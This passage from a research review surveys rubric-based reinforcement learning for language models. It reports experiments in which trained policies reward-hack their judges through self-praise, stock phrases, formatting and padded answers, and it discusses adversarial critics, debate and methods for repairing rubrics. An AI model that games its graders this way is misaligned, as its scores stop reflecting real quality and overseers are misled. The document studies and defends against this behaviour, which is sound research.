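Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, studied the habit under controlled conditions. They trained Qwen3-4B on an ordinary judge's score plus a bonus of 0.5 whenever a second judge found a chosen feature, which was either self-praise, certain words, a phrase of blessing or a particular format. They tested each feature on both medical conversations and general instructions, for a total of eight runs.

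The policy learned to exploit the bonus in six of the eight. Self-praise took the longest, with an onset around step 460 in medicine and 478 in general instructions. Early in training, answers that praised themselves were less likely to do the task well, so the policy had less reason to repeat them. Self-praise also did the most damage to the trained skill:

| Training | HealthBench, after medical training | IFBench, after training on instructions |
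|---|---|---|
| None | 42.8 | 31.7 |
| No bonus | 47.4 | 33.3 |
| Bonus for self-praise | 36.1 | 23.7 |

In the other two runs, the policy never learned to exploit the bonus. Wang and colleagues suspect that the rewarded feature was too rare in that kind of answer for the policy to discover it in time. The bonus was also large and deliberate, so the experiment doesn't show how often ordinary judges have a weakness like this.

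### When the judge is right and the list is incomplete

Mahmoud and colleagues tested for the second failure in their medical run with the strong judge, which mostly applied the lists correctly. The three panel models compared the trained model's answers with the original model's on 500 prompts. They preferred the trained model on 85.8% of prompts with the lists, but preferred the original on 78.4% without them.

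In the comparison without lists, the panel also rated each answer from 1 to 7 on several qualities. The table gives the averages.

| Quality | Original model | Trained model | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 4.56 | 5.63 | +1.07 |
| Factual correctness | 4.85 | 4.00 | −0.85 |
| Conciseness | 5.71 | 2.80 | −2.91 |
| Relevance | 5.91 | 4.82 | −1.10 |
| Safety | 5.76 | 5.61 | −0.15 |
| Overall | 4.91 | 3.89 | −1.02 |

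Only completeness improved. The answers grew from about 2,100 characters to about 5,800. In a comparison of all four runs, the overall rating in medicine fell by 2.26 points with the weak judge and 0.95 with the strong one. In science, it fell by 1.65 and 0.31 respectively. The stronger judge reduced the decline by more than half in both fields but did not prevent it.

Mahmoud and colleagues suggest that the cause may be the shortage of absence criteria described earlier. The policy improved almost entirely on presence criteria.

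| Type of criterion | Share of weight | Met by original model | Met by trained model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Makes a specific statement | 49.4% | 21.1% | 33.7% |
| Lists several items | 17.9% | 28.0% | 46.1% |
| Includes a safety disclaimer | 8.4% | 25.6% | 60.4% |
| All presence criteria | 90.2% | 27.6% | 42.5% |
| All absence criteria | 8.6% | 51.6% | 49.6% |

The biggest gain was on criteria for safety disclaimers, such as advice to consult a doctor. The trained model met these criteria more than twice as often, but the panel rated its answers slightly less safe. A stock sentence can meet such a criterion without making the rest of the answer safer.

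The researchers also compared answers to the same prompt at different stages of training. Answers that met more presence criteria were usually longer, with a correlation of 0.53, and contained more false claims, with a correlation of 0.20. But the share of claims that were false had almost no correlation with the number of presence criteria met (−0.01). The longer answers probably contained more false claims mainly because they contained more claims. Meeting absence criteria had no relationship with length.

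### How strong is this evidence?

The panel's instructions for the comparison without lists may have exaggerated the decline. The panel had to count false claims and score a long answer with several errors below a shorter, fully accurate one. For factual correctness, a rating of 5 meant one or two minor errors and 1 meant five or more. An answer three times as long, with the same share of false claims, would therefore get a lower rating. A patient might reasonably prefer the shorter answer too, but someone who wanted thorough coverage might not.

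No person compared the two models' answers. Mahmoud and colleagues did check how well the panel applies lists, using about 3,200 expert verdicts in each subject on answers from older models. On macro-F1, an accuracy measure that gives equal weight to "met" and "not met", the panel models scored between 79.4 and 81.3 out of 100, within the range of agreement between human graders. But the strong training judge did about as well, scoring 80.2 in medicine and 80.1 in science. When it disagrees with the panel, the panel may be wrong, so some of the 15–21% exploitation rate may not be exploitation. The weak judge scored 76.3 and 74.5, so its disagreements with the panel are better evidence of exploitation.

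The explanation based on presence criteria also rests only on a correlation. Testing it would require training on the same prompts with more absence criteria or different weights, which Mahmoud and colleagues did not do. The compensation described earlier, in which easy criteria outweigh an essential one, could produce similar answers even if the list had many absence criteria.

Each setting was trained only once, so chance differences between runs could affect the sizes of the changes. The direction of the changes is more certain, because in all four runs completeness rose while factual correctness, conciseness and relevance fell.

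The effect was much weaker on HealthBench's prompts, where the same trained model's overall rating fell by only 0.24. The panel without lists preferred the original in 57% of the cases with a clear winner under both methods. Mahmoud and colleagues connect the smaller effect with HealthBench's larger share of absence criteria. That share can't explain the ratings, because the model never trained on HealthBench's lists and the panel rated the answers without seeing them. A more likely reason is that the answers grew less, to 1.7 times their original length instead of 2.8 times.

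*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* offers some independent support for the main finding. Two judges given no criteria also preferred an untrained model's medical answers to those of a model trained on lists. But both studies used RubricHub's medical lists, so a weakness in that collection could explain both results. The paper also found that the same training improved writing, so the damage isn't inevitable.

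Gaps in test suites did even less harm in Zhang's experiment with basic Python tasks, where training on about three tests per task worked nearly as well as training on 105. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's model may explain the difference. A program can pass a few tests without getting worse on untested inputs, but in a medical answer, every item added to satisfy a criterion takes up space and may introduce another error.

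## Can a critic look for the criterion that fails, instead of checking them all?

Longer lists leave fewer gaps, but the judge must check every answer against every criterion. Suppose a training step uses 256 prompts, samples eight answers to each and checks 20 criteria per answer. The judge then gives 256 × 8 × 20 = 40,960 verdicts per step, or about 20 million over 500 steps.

A single failure is enough to show that an answer doesn't meet every criterion. Some researchers therefore train a *critic*, a model that reads an answer and proposes a criterion it is likely to fail. An outside check, the *validator*, then determines whether the answer fails that criterion. This could make it unnecessary to check most of the criteria, and it could also find faults that aren't on any list. It works only if the critic usually finds a fault when there is one and the validator can judge whatever criterion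 the critic proposes.

### What the verdicts cost

Rao and Callison-Burch (2026) provide some current prices in *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*. They had three fast, cheap language models give 5,003 verdicts on 1,021 texts that people had already judged. Each model did this once with one criterion per call and once with all of a text's criteria in one call. The table scales their costs up to 40,960 verdicts.

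| Judge | One criterion per call | All criteria in one call |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | $15 | $8 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | $34 | $28 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | $169 | $94 |

With one criterion per call, 500 training steps would cost between about $7,500 and $84,000.

Checking each criterion in a separate call took 4.9 times as many requests as asking for all the verdicts at once, but cost only 1.23 to 1.82 times as much. Most of the money pays for the text the judge writes, and the judge reasons about every criterion either way. The saving from asking for all the verdicts at once tends to grow with the length of the list. For Gemini, separate calls cost 1.33 times as much on texts with two criteria and 2.47 times as much on texts with ten.

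The main risk of judging the whole list in a single call is the *halo effect*, a bias known from human grading. The judge's overall impression of the answer may influence every verdict. One garbled reply can also lose all the verdicts for an answer.

Rao and Callison-Burch found little difference in average accuracy between the two methods. Across 27 comparisons, a single call was clearly better in two (by about 6 points, both on essays by language learners) and clearly worse in two (by about 5 points). But the methods disagreed on 12% to 24% of individual verdicts, whereas repeating the same single-call requests changed only 7% to 14%. In training, a few changed verdicts can alter which of eight answers gets the highest reward.

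Grouping saves much more when the judge is an agent that works through several steps before giving its verdicts. In *Verifying Agents in Rubric-Graded Environments* (2026), checking four criteria per session cost $71.85, and checking 64 cost $9.87. The best results came from 16 per session, at $25.72, although the differences in accuracy were small. Training a small judge for the job can also save money. *Think-with-Rubrics* (2026) trains a judge with 8 billion parameters to imitate one with 32 billion, and has it check the whole list in one pass.

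The cost of verdicts that only require reading the answer may soon be negligible. Rao and Callison-Burch also tested Jev, a model that returns a probability for each permitted verdict and writes no text. At its price, 40,960 verdicts would cost about 50 cents. It was significantly less accurate than the language models judging one criterion at a time in four of 27 comparisons, and significantly more accurate in four. If this result holds in training, cost is a weak argument for using a critic on such verdicts, though it remains a good one where each check means searching an encyclopaedia or running an experiment. Cheaper verdicts also wouldn't supply criteria that are missing from the list.

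### From every criterion to the worst one

Mian Wu and colleagues released *RLAC* in November 2025 and presented it at the ICLR conference in 2026. The name is short for Reinforcement Learning with Adversarial Critic. Their derivation starts from the strict objective described at the beginning, which multiplies all the verdicts together. Each verdict is 0 or 1, so the product equals the lowest verdict:

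$$\prod_{c\in C(s)}R(s,a,c)=\min_{c\in C(s)}R(s,a,c)$$

To score an answer, it is therefore enough to know its worst verdict. This doesn't make the problem easier by itself, because finding the worst verdict could still mean checking everything. RLAC hands the search to a critic, written $\pi_c$:

$$\max_{\pi}\;\min_{\pi_c}\;\mathbb{E}_{s}\,\mathbb{E}_{a\sim\pi(\cdot\mid s)}\,\mathbb{E}_{c\sim\pi_c(\cdot\mid s,a)}\big[R(s,a,c)\big]$$

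The critic proposes criteria to minimize the average verdict, and the policy writes answers to maximize it. If an answer has a fault, a perfect critic always proposes a criterion that exposes it, so the reward is 0. If the answer has no fault, it passes every proposed criterion and the reward is 1. So with a perfect critic, this objective is the same as the strict one, and nobody has to write out $C(s)$.

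The statistical selection described earlier also saves verdicts, but it can only choose from an existing list.

### One round of training

A round of RLAC works like this:

1. The policy writes several answers to each instruction. In the experiments, these were ten biographies of one person or eight programs for one problem.
2. The critic reads each answer and proposes criteria that it might fail.
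3. The validator checks each proposal and returns 1 if the answer passes and 0 if it fails.
4. DPO trains the policy to prefer answers that passed over answers to the same instruction that failed.
5. DPO also trains the critic, which learns to prefer proposals that exposed a real fault over proposals that were invalid or that the answer passed.

The next round starts from the updated models. As with GRPO, the policy learns nothing from an instruction if its answers all pass or all fail.

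For biographies, the critic gives the number of a sentence and states the false claim in at most eight words. The validator first checks that the sentence makes this claim, because otherwise the critic could win by inventing a false one. It then looks the claim up in Wikipedia, using the part of FActScore that checks single facts.

For code, the critic proposes an input. The validator runs a reference solution and the policy's program on that input and compares their outputs.

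*RLAC* includes examples of what the critic learns. One biography claimed that the Islamic scholar Amina Wadud was the first woman to lead a Friday prayer in a major American mosque. Before training, the critic disputed that Wadud was a prominent scholar based in the United States. After training, it disputed that the prayer took place in a mosque. The prayer was held in a church hall in New York.

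In the code example, the policy had to write a function that resizes a drawing canvas and fills the new area with empty pixels. The untrained critic proposed enlarging an empty canvas, which can't reveal much. The trained critic proposed enlarging a canvas that already had a drawing on it, and the function erased the drawing.

### A biography with three false facts

Suppose a biography states 30 facts and three are false. A validator that checks one fact at random has a 10% chance of catching a false one. The table compares this with other ways of choosing which fact to check, including a hypothetical critic that picks a false fact 80% of the time.

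| Facts checked | Chance of catching a false one |
|---|---|
| 1 at random | 10% |
| 4 at random | 36% |
| 12 at random | 80% |
| All 30 | 100% |
| 1 chosen by the critic | 80% |

One check with this critic finds an error about as often as twelve random checks. It also gives the policy a much clearer signal. A completely true biography always passes. With one random check, the biography with three errors passes 90% of the time, so its average reward is only 0.1 lower. With the critic, it passes 20% of the time, so its average reward is 0.8 lower.

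The average reward from a random check, 27/30, is the biography's FActScore, so random checking gives partial credit with added noise. A perfect critic applies the all-or-nothing rule, and real critics fall in between. An imperfect critic is usually more likely to find an error in a biography with ten errors than in one with a single error, so the policy still gets some credit for improving an answer that isn't yet perfect.

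### Results on biographies

Wu and colleagues trained on biographies of 120 people and tested on 50 others. They compared RLAC with FactTune-FS, which checks every fact, and with the reward model ArmoRM. The table gives the averages for eight-sentence biographies written by Qwen3-8B.

| Training | True facts | False facts | FActScore | Checks during training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 22.5 | 12.0 | 0.653 | – |
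| ArmoRM | 23.3 | 8.9 | 0.723 | – |
| Every fact checked | 25.1 | 3.8 | 0.867 | 438,949 |
| RLAC | 24.3 | 3.0 | 0.889 | 76,800 |

RLAC did slightly better than checking every fact, with 5.7 times fewer checks. The saving is less than 30-fold because in practice the critic proposes four criteria per biography. With 10 biographies for each of 120 people, that comes to 4,800 checks per round, or 76,800 over sixteen rounds. The saving grows with the length of the text. It was 4.4-fold for four-sentence biographies, which contain about 17 facts. On descriptions of medical conditions it was 6.8-fold, with FActScores of 0.955 for RLAC and 0.945 for checking everything.

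The gain in accuracy is less certain than the saving. Over three repetitions of the training with the smaller Qwen3-4B, RLAC averaged 0.831 and checking every fact averaged 0.793, with standard deviations of 0.016 and 0.017. The 0.022 lead in the table is not much larger than those standard deviations.

One reason checking fewer facts works better may be that splitting a text into facts produces near-duplicates. Wu and colleagues give the example of a sentence describing Aaron Kwok as a renowned Hong Kong singer and actor, which can yield separate facts that he is a singer, an actor, a Hong Kong singer, a Hong Kong actor and a renowned Hong Kong singer. If Kwok weren't a singer, that one mistake would count three times.

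The critic also needed time to become useful. Early in training, the biographies' score fell slightly, from 0.653 to 0.641, because many of the "mistakes" the critic proposed were trivial or weren't mistakes.

These experiments test whether a critic reduces the number of checks needed. They provide little evidence about incomplete lists, because FActScore can already list a biography's claims and neither method looks for omissions.

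### Results on code

Programs are a better test because nobody can list all their test cases. Wu and colleagues trained two versions of Qwen2.5-Coder-7B and averaged nine scores from standard coding benchmarks. They mainly compared the results with AceCoder-Rule, which rewards programs for passing a fixed set of tests.

| Training | Base version | Instruction-tuned version |
|---|---|---|
| None | 50.8 | 55.1 |
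| Reward model | 49.1 | 55.3 |
| Fixed tests | 52.3 | 55.9 |
| RLAC | 53.2 | 56.6 |

RLAC ran an average of 96 tests per problem in training, a little over a quarter of AceCoder-Rule's 357. The totals differ 41-fold, about 192,000 against 7.86 million, partly because RLAC trained on 2,000 problems and AceCoder-Rule on about 22,000. The validator also has to run the reference solution on each new input. None of this has much effect on total compute, because tests take little compute to run, and the researchers say they report the count only for completeness.

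RLAC did at least as well with an eleventh of the problems, which is more interesting. A model may learn more per problem from tests aimed at its program's weak points than from a fixed set. However, the experiment doesn't include training with fixed tests on the same 2,000 problems, so it can't show how much of the result is due to the critic. The lead is also small. For the instruction-tuned version, RLAC was ahead on six of the nine scores and behind on two. Its largest lead was 2.4 points on HumanEval, or four of the 164 problems.

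### What happens if the critic doesn't learn?

Training a second model takes a lot of work, so Wu and colleagues tested whether it was necessary. In one run they froze the critic, so that it kept proposing criteria but never improved. In another they replaced the validator's verdicts with random ones. The table gives the results for eight-sentence biographies written by Qwen3-4B.

| Training | True facts | False facts | FActScore |
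|---|---|---|---|
| None | 19.6 | 12.1 | 0.619 |
| RLAC with random verdicts | 19.8 | 12.8 | 0.607 |
| RLAC with a frozen critic | 17.8 | 3.8 | 0.825 |
| RLAC | 21.6 | 4.8 | 0.817 |

Random verdicts did not improve the policy, as expected. The frozen critic surprisingly led to the highest FActScore, but the policy achieved this by stating fewer facts, about 21.5 per biography instead of 26.4. Wu and colleagues therefore don't count the higher score as a genuine improvement.

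That's reasonable, since most readers would probably accept one extra error in exchange for four extra true facts. But under the strict objective, an answer is correct if all its claims are true, and the frozen critic's policy made fewer false claims. Preferring the other policy requires another criterion, that a biography should say enough. The critic could never propose this, because its prompt asks only for false claims. So a critic can miss criteria too, and whoever writes its prompt decides some of what it misses.

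There is better evidence that a frozen critic gets worse at finding faults. The share of its proposals that the biographies passed rose quickly to about 81% when the critic was frozen, but slowly to about 60% when it kept learning. On code, the share of a frozen critic's tests that exposed real errors fell from 42.3% to 33.9% in three rounds, while the trained critic's share stayed above 39%. A policy can learn to avoid the faults that a fixed critic looks for, just as it can learn the quirks of a fixed judge.

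The effect on the finished programs is harder to see. The model scored 92.1% on HumanEval after training with the frozen critic and 93.3% after training with the learning critic, a difference of two problems.

### How good does the critic have to be?

RLAC's reward equals the strict objective only if the critic finds a failing criterion whenever one exists. No real critic does, and a weaker one makes the policy look better than it is. Suppose a share $q$ of the policy's answers are fully correct, and the critic exposes a fault in a share $d$ of the others. With one proposal per answer and a validator that makes no mistakes, the average reward is

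$$q+(1-q)(1-d)$$

The fully correct answers all pass, and so do the faulty answers that the critic misses. Very different situations can lead to the same reward:

| Fully correct answers | Faulty answers the critic catches | Average reward |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 100% | 0.60 |
| 20% | 50% | 0.60 |
| 0% | 40% | 0.60 |

A trainer therefore can't tell from a rising reward alone whether the policy has improved or the critic is missing more of the policy's failures.

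The biography experiments seem closer to the bottom row than the top. After training, the test biographies still contained three to five false facts out of about 27, so most of them probably had at least one. A random check would have found a false fact 11% to 18% of the time. The trained critic found one about 40% of the time, which is two to four times the random rate but still less than half. This comparison is rough because the 40% comes from training and the other figures come from the test.

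Yet the training worked, because it only requires better answers to pass more often than worse ones. If a critic misses all kinds of faults equally often, the reward is noisier but still favours the better answer. The danger is a kind of fault that the critic never looks for. An answer with only that fault always passes, so training does not discourage it. If the fault also makes other criteria easier to meet, training encourages it.

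Training the critic won't necessarily stop it from missing failures. The critic learns only from criteria that it proposes, so if it never proposes testing a program's speed, it gets no verdicts from which to learn that speed is a weakness. In RLAC's biography experiments, the policy and the critic start as copies of the same model. If both have the same wrong birth year for somebody, nothing would lead the critic to propose checking it.

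### What the validator has to know

RLAC needs a validator that can check any criterion the critic thinks of, whereas a checklist only needs a judge that can apply the criteria on the list.

For code, that required a reference solution for each problem. The training problems came without solutions, so Wu and colleagues had Qwen2.5-Coder-7B-Instruct write them and kept the ones that passed the dataset's original tests. The method therefore still depends on a fixed list of tests. If those tests miss a case, the reference may get it wrong, and the validator will then penalise a correct program and reward one that makes the same mistake. In one of the two experiments, the policy started as the same model that wrote the references, which makes shared mistakes more likely. Using references from GPT-4o instead gave an average of 56.5, almost the same as before, so the problem doesn't seem to have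 affected the benchmark scores much.

A reference can also rule out a useful test. The validator accepts an input only if the reference runs and gives a well-defined output. Suppose the reference for the `divide` function from earlier crashes when `b` is 0. The validator would reject that input, so the policy's program could crash on it too without losing reward.

Open-ended tasks raise a more basic difficulty, because the validator has to decide whether a criterion belongs to the task as well as whether the answer meets it. In the warfarin example, where the user asks about ibuprofen, a critic might propose that the answer should ask whether the user has already taken the ibuprofen. The validator can easily confirm that the answer doesn't ask this, but it also has to decide whether the question is needed. A critic that earns a reward for every failed criterion could equally well propose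 that the answer should include a Latin translation, which almost every answer would fail to do.

Biographies avoid this problem because every claim in them ought to be true, and programs mostly avoid it because the reference defines the right output. For advice, stories or research reports, somebody has to decide what belongs, which is the same judgement that made the list hard to write. Wu and colleagues expect RLAC to extend to stories and scientific writing, but they tested it only on biographies, medical descriptions and code.

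### A test without a source of truth

Ong, Ryan and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning with Comparative Evidence for Social Intelligence*, adapted RLAC to tasks where the answer can't be looked up, such as working out why people in a video act as they do, what a speaker feels, whether a speaker is joking, or what a user would like given an earlier conversation. The validator was a frozen copy of the untrained model, Qwen3.5-9B. It received the same material as the policy and judged whether that material supported the claim the critic had picked. The researchers didn't tell it that a critic had chosen the claim, since that might have biased its judgment against it.

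The table gives the change from the untrained model's score, averaged over three training runs.

| Training reward | Intentions | Feelings | Humour | Preferences |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frozen copy judges the answer directly | +2.1 | +2.5 | −2.7 | +2.0 |
| Fixed lists of criteria | +0.4 | +0.2 | +1.6 | +11.7 |
| RLAC | +1.5 | +2.3 | −1.2 | +10.6 |
| The researchers' own method | +3.2 | +6.1 | +6.4 | +30.7 |

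RLAC did about as well as fixed lists overall, so the critic brought no clear benefit here. This result may underestimate the method, because Ong and colleagues limited the critic's training to keep compute comparable. Training on every answer would have given the critic 4,608 examples per round and taken about four times as much compute as training the policy, so they used 600. Their estimate also shows that counting checks omits the compute needed to train the critic, which can be large even when the critic saves most of the validator's work.

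The researchers' own method compares answers in pairs. If "Nice job" could be praise or sarcasm, a model writes tests that favour one reading over the other, such as whether the speaker's tone matches the words. The validator checks each test against the clip, and the answer with the most support gets the reward. The combined verdicts on speakers' feelings were right 54% of the time with one test and 69% with twelve. Relying on a single check, as RLAC's derivation does, is risky when the validator is often wrong.

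A critic can make this worse by searching for the validator's mistakes. Suppose a validator wrongly rejects 5% of true facts, and a biography states 30 facts, all true. Checking one fact at random would fail the biography 5% of the time. But if the errors are independent, the validator has a 79% chance of rejecting at least one of the 30. A critic that learned to spot such facts would get a reward for each one, and the policy would lose its reward for a perfect biography.

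Using a different company's model as the validator may not help much. Rao and Callison-Burch found that when one judge was wrong, judges from other companies gave the same wrong verdict more often than chance would predict.

### How this resembles debate

In *AI safety via debate* (2018), Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed training two models to argue against each other in front of a human judge. They hoped that refuting a lie would be easier than telling a convincing one. The judge doesn't have to check a whole argument, because an opponent can win by exposing one false step. RLAC relies on the same asymmetry, with the critic as the opponent and the validator as the judge.

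In RLAC, however, the exchange ends after one objection. The policy can't reply that the Latin translation is irrelevant, or that the reference solution is wrong. In a debate it could, and the two sides could keep narrowing their disagreement until it was simple enough for the judge to settle. Debate might therefore work with a judge who knows less than RLAC's validator needs to, but it takes more steps and requires a judge who isn't swayed by a clever reply.

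Both methods also fail if the opponent can't find the flaw. Beth Barnes and Christiano described this problem for debate in 2020, after experiments with human debaters. A dishonest debater can make an argument so long and complicated that the honest one knows it must contain a mistake but can't say where. The equivalent in RLAC would be a long program that fails only on inputs the critic can't work out, and it would keep earning the full reward.

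## Can an incomplete list be repaired during training?

Trainers can repair an incomplete list, and models trained with repaired lists are usually somewhat better than those trained with the originals. Most methods find the gaps by comparing answers, so they miss any fault that all the answers share or that the judge doesn't detect. Unlike RLAC, which uses a critic and no list, these methods keep the list and change its criteria, their wording or weights, or which of them count at each step. Some methods make these changes during training and others make them beforehand.

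### Adding criteria as the policy changes

*Online Rubrics Elicitation from Pairwise Comparisons* (Rezaei, Vacareanu and colleagues, 2025) describes a question about how to test for carbon dioxide. The list awards 9 points for mentioning that limewater turns milky, and two answers get full marks for doing so. One also says that the reaction is specific to carbon dioxide, which is useful. The other adds that the milky substance dissolves slightly in acid, which is true but irrelevant.

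Their method, OnlineRubrics, looks for such differences at every training step:

1. The current policy writes eight answers to a prompt, and a control model writes eight more. The control is either the original model or the policy from the previous step.
2. Another model, o3-mini, compares the answers in pairs. It turns each meaningful difference that the list doesn't cover into a weighted criterion.
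3. A further prompt removes duplicates, which leaves about eight new criteria.
4. GRPO scores the answers on the original list plus the new criteria. The next step starts again from the original list.

The researchers justify this with a bound on how far an incomplete list can misdirect training:

$$\|g_U-g_R\|\;\le\;\sqrt{\mathbb{E}\,\|\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta\|^2}\;\cdot\;\|w_I\|_1$$

Here $g_U$ is the change to the policy that the complete list would produce, and $g_R$ is the change that the incomplete list produces. The square root measures how sensitive the policy's answers are to small changes in its parameters, and $\|w_I\|_1$ is the total weight of the missing criteria. Adding a missing criterion shrinks the bound. But the proof assumes that every listed criterion belongs to the task, and an invented criterion would introduce its own error.

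Rezaei and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on 1,500 general prompts and, separately, on 1,864 science and mathematics prompts, all with human-written lists. The last column of the table comes from the science and mathematics training.

| Training reward | AlpacaEval | AlpacaEval, adjusted for length | Arena-Hard | GPQA-Diamond |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30.0 | 28.2 | 50.0 | 34.7 |
| Human-written lists | 46.4 | 28.0 | 52.4 | 36.2 |
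| Plus criteria drawn from single answers | 48.1 | 29.4 | 51.1 | 33.6 |
| Plus criteria drawn from pairs | 55.0 | 30.4 | 56.5 | 38.1 |

Criteria drawn from pairs of answers helped more than criteria drawn from single answers on every test. The gain over human-written lists on GPQA-Diamond was small, about four of its 198 questions.

For research tasks, the model that writes the list may not know the relevant facts. *DR Tulu* (Shao, Asai and colleagues, 2025) therefore starts with a web search and has a model write the first criteria from the results. At each training step, GPT-4.1 reads all the sampled answers and the sources retrieved for them. It then adds positive criteria for useful content and negative criteria for bad habits, such as copying sources word for word, which makes the citations look more accurate.

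The method then deletes any added criterion on which all the answers score the same, and keeps those on which scores vary most. This reduces the amount of judging, and the deleted criteria would have given GRPO no training signal at that step. But suppose a criterion against copying works so well that copying disappears from the answers. All the answers then score the same on that criterion, so the method deletes it, and nothing penalises copying until it returns and GPT-4.1 detects it again.

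Without the added criteria, the average score on three benchmarks was up to 2 points lower, and the gap widened as training continued. The initial search also helped. After 500 steps with fixed lists, models averaged 56.7 with lists based on a search and 55.6 with lists written from memory. The repairs don't seem to need a strong model. The policy started from Qwen3-8B, and when that same model wrote and judged the criteria, the policy reached 58.3 after 1,000 steps, versus 59.6 with the GPT models.

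### Telling excellent answers from good ones

Some gaps do more damage than others. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Chasing the Tail*, argue that a reward mainly needs to rank the best answers correctly. They treat training as a reweighting of the original model's answers. If the reward gives an answer rank $q$, from 0 for the worst to 1 for the best, training multiplies its probability by an amount proportional to $\exp(q/\beta)$. A smaller $\beta$ lets the policy move further from the original model. The average true rank of the trained policy's answers is then

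$$\frac{\int_0^1 T(q)\,\exp(q/\beta)\,dq}{\int_0^1 \exp(q/\beta)\,dq}$$

where $T(q)$ is the true rank of the answer that the reward places at $q$. With $\beta=0.1$, training favours a top-ranked answer over a middling one by a factor of $e^5$, or about 148. The table gives the result of the formula for three rewards.

| Mistake in the reward | Average true rank after training |
|---|---|
| None | 0.900 |
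| Worst half of the answers in reverse order | 0.898 |
| Best half of the answers in reverse order | 0.595 |

Confusing bad answers with terrible ones does almost no harm, because the trained policy rarely writes either. However, the theoretical model is simplified. It assumes that two equally good answers always get the same score, so it does not cover rewards that favor padding.

Before training, Zhang and colleagues revise the list so that it better distinguishes among the best answers. They have GPT-4.1 write a first list and use it to score answers from strong models. They then ask GPT-4.1 what distinguishes the two highest-scoring answers, and revise the list. In one medical example, two good answers tied until the revision added a criterion about the need for urgent imaging to confirm the diagnosis.

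After training with the first lists, the base version of Qwen3-8B won 21.7% of comparisons against the finished Qwen3-8B on medical questions. It won 22.4% with lists revised once using a weaker model's answers, 26.5% with lists revised once using a strong model's answers, and 34.4% with lists revised four times using answers from several strong models. The four revisions also delayed the late decline in quality but did not prevent it. Even after these revisions, the lists matched GPT-4.1's choice between two strong answers only 47.9% of the time, up from 40.3% for the first lists, with ties counted as wrong.

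*SibylSense* (Xu, Potje and colleagues, 2026) uses expert answers as the standard. It scores each criterion by how much better the expert's answer does on it than sampled answers do. A memory stores the best criteria in each category, and a model uses it to write lists for new prompts that have no expert answer. Eight expert answers are enough to build the memory. *SibylSense* then trains a policy on the resulting lists and uses the policy's answers as harder comparisons.

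One prompt described a stroke patient with a blocked large artery, five hours after the symptoms began. The trained policy's answer was detailed and plausible, but less clear than the expert's about why surgeons should remove the clot instead of giving a drug to dissolve it. Comparing the two answers led to a new criterion, which requires an answer to explain why the recommended treatment is better than the alternatives.

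The memory also contained the criterion "Avoids markdown formatting and presents the answer in a single paragraph", in a category with scores up to the maximum of 1. This criterion probably describes how the experts' answers happened to look. A criterion can perfectly separate expert answers from others even if it is unrelated to why the expert answers are better.

### Attacking the list before training

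The methods so far rely on useful contrasts arising by chance. *Rubric Armor* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) creates them deliberately. An attacking model tries to write an answer that meets every criterion but fails the task, and explains what is wrong with it. If a judge confirms that the answer gets full marks, a quality judge that can't see the list decides whether the fault is real and serious. If it is, a repair model revises the list. The method keeps the revision only if the bad answer now fails and a reviewer finds the other valid criteria intact. The process stops after seven rounds, or earlier if three in a row produce no accepted revision.

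On nine sets of answer pairs, the repaired lists picked the better answer 77.1% of the time on average, compared with 70.1% for unrepaired lists and 74.0% for lists made with the *Chasing the Tail* method. Accuracy was only 71.7% when the attacker described possible faults without writing out the bad answers. On JudgeBench, the lists grew only from 4.36 to 4.66 criteria on average, so the gain came from better criteria rather than more of them. Strong models benefited less on the same benchmark. Accuracy rose from 62.1% to 73.6% with Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, but only from 85.4% to 86.3% with GLM-5.1.

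### How a padded answer loses its reward

The four criteria for the warfarin question have a total weight of 14. A 150-word answer and a 600-word answer could both meet all four and score 14/14, even if the longer one adds a history of warfarin that the user doesn't need.

OnlineRubrics would detect the padding if it compared these two answers. It might add the criterion "leaves out background that the user doesn't need", with a weight of 3. The short answer would then score 17/17 and the long one 14/17, or 0.82, so GRPO would make padding less likely. Detection depends on which answers are used as the control. The original model's answers stay short, so the difference in length grows as the policy's answers get longer. If the control answers come from the previous step, they are almost as long as the current ones, and o3-mini could easily miss padding that grows by a few words per step.

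RubricArmor could fix the same fault before training. Its attacker writes an answer that meets all four criteria but buries the warning about bleeding under 500 words of history. If the quality judge finds that this seriously harms the answer, the repaired list might require the warning in the first two sentences. The list would probably still allow mild padding, because RubricArmor repairs it only when the judge finds serious harm.

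Neither method seems to remove the incentive completely. With OnlineRubrics, the AlpacaEval score rose from 30.0 to 55.0, but the length-adjusted score rose only from 28.2 to 30.4, so most of the gain probably came from longer answers. Yang and colleagues trained the same 7-billion-parameter model with RubricArmor's lists. Its score rose from 27.7 to 39.6, and its length-adjusted score rose from 28.9 to 33.6.

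### Rewording criteria and hiding them

Even when a criterion is on the list, a grader can give credit for it to an answer that doesn't meet it. Fan and Yoon (2026), in *MetaRubric*, took 1,000 answers that had earned credit for a criterion and had GPT-5.5 delete everything that met it. GPT-4o-mini still gave credit in 82.0% of cases where it had credited the intact answer, and GPT-5.4-mini in 69.8%.

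One partial remedy is to limit the credit an answer can receive. The judge scores separately whether the answer meets the criterion, whether it contains the required content, and whether the evidence supports it, and only the lowest score counts.

One method revises the list between stages of training. A model reads the policy's recent answers and rewrites criteria that are too loose. For example, "considers the patient's location" might become "asks for the patient's location", so that a remark about regional differences no longer earns credit. The method accepts a revision only if it improves agreement with a panel of reference judges and keeps the original meaning. It also raises the weights of groups of criteria that the policy often fails, but never lets an optional criterion outweigh an essential one of the same type. These rules keep the list from drifting, but they also prevent it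 from gaining requirements that were missing from the original list.

A 4-billion-parameter model trained with MetaRubric scored 13.0 for accuracy on the hard part of HealthBench. Freezing the criteria's wording and weights lowered this to 9.9. A new model trained on the finished list from the beginning scored only 9.0, barely above the untrained model's 8.8. Fan and Yoon suggest that revisions help most when they match the model's current mistakes. They ran each setting once, so chance may explain part of the difference.

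Rubric Dropout keeps the criteria unchanged but leaves out a random share of them at each training step. Yang and colleagues, whose experiments on late decline appeared earlier, score all 16 answers to a prompt on the same remaining criteria so that the rewards stay comparable. A stock format that satisfies "well-organized" then earns nothing for it on the steps that omit this criterion.

The table gives the stronger judge's scores for the 8-billion-parameter model, again with "late" meaning the average over steps 400 to 600.

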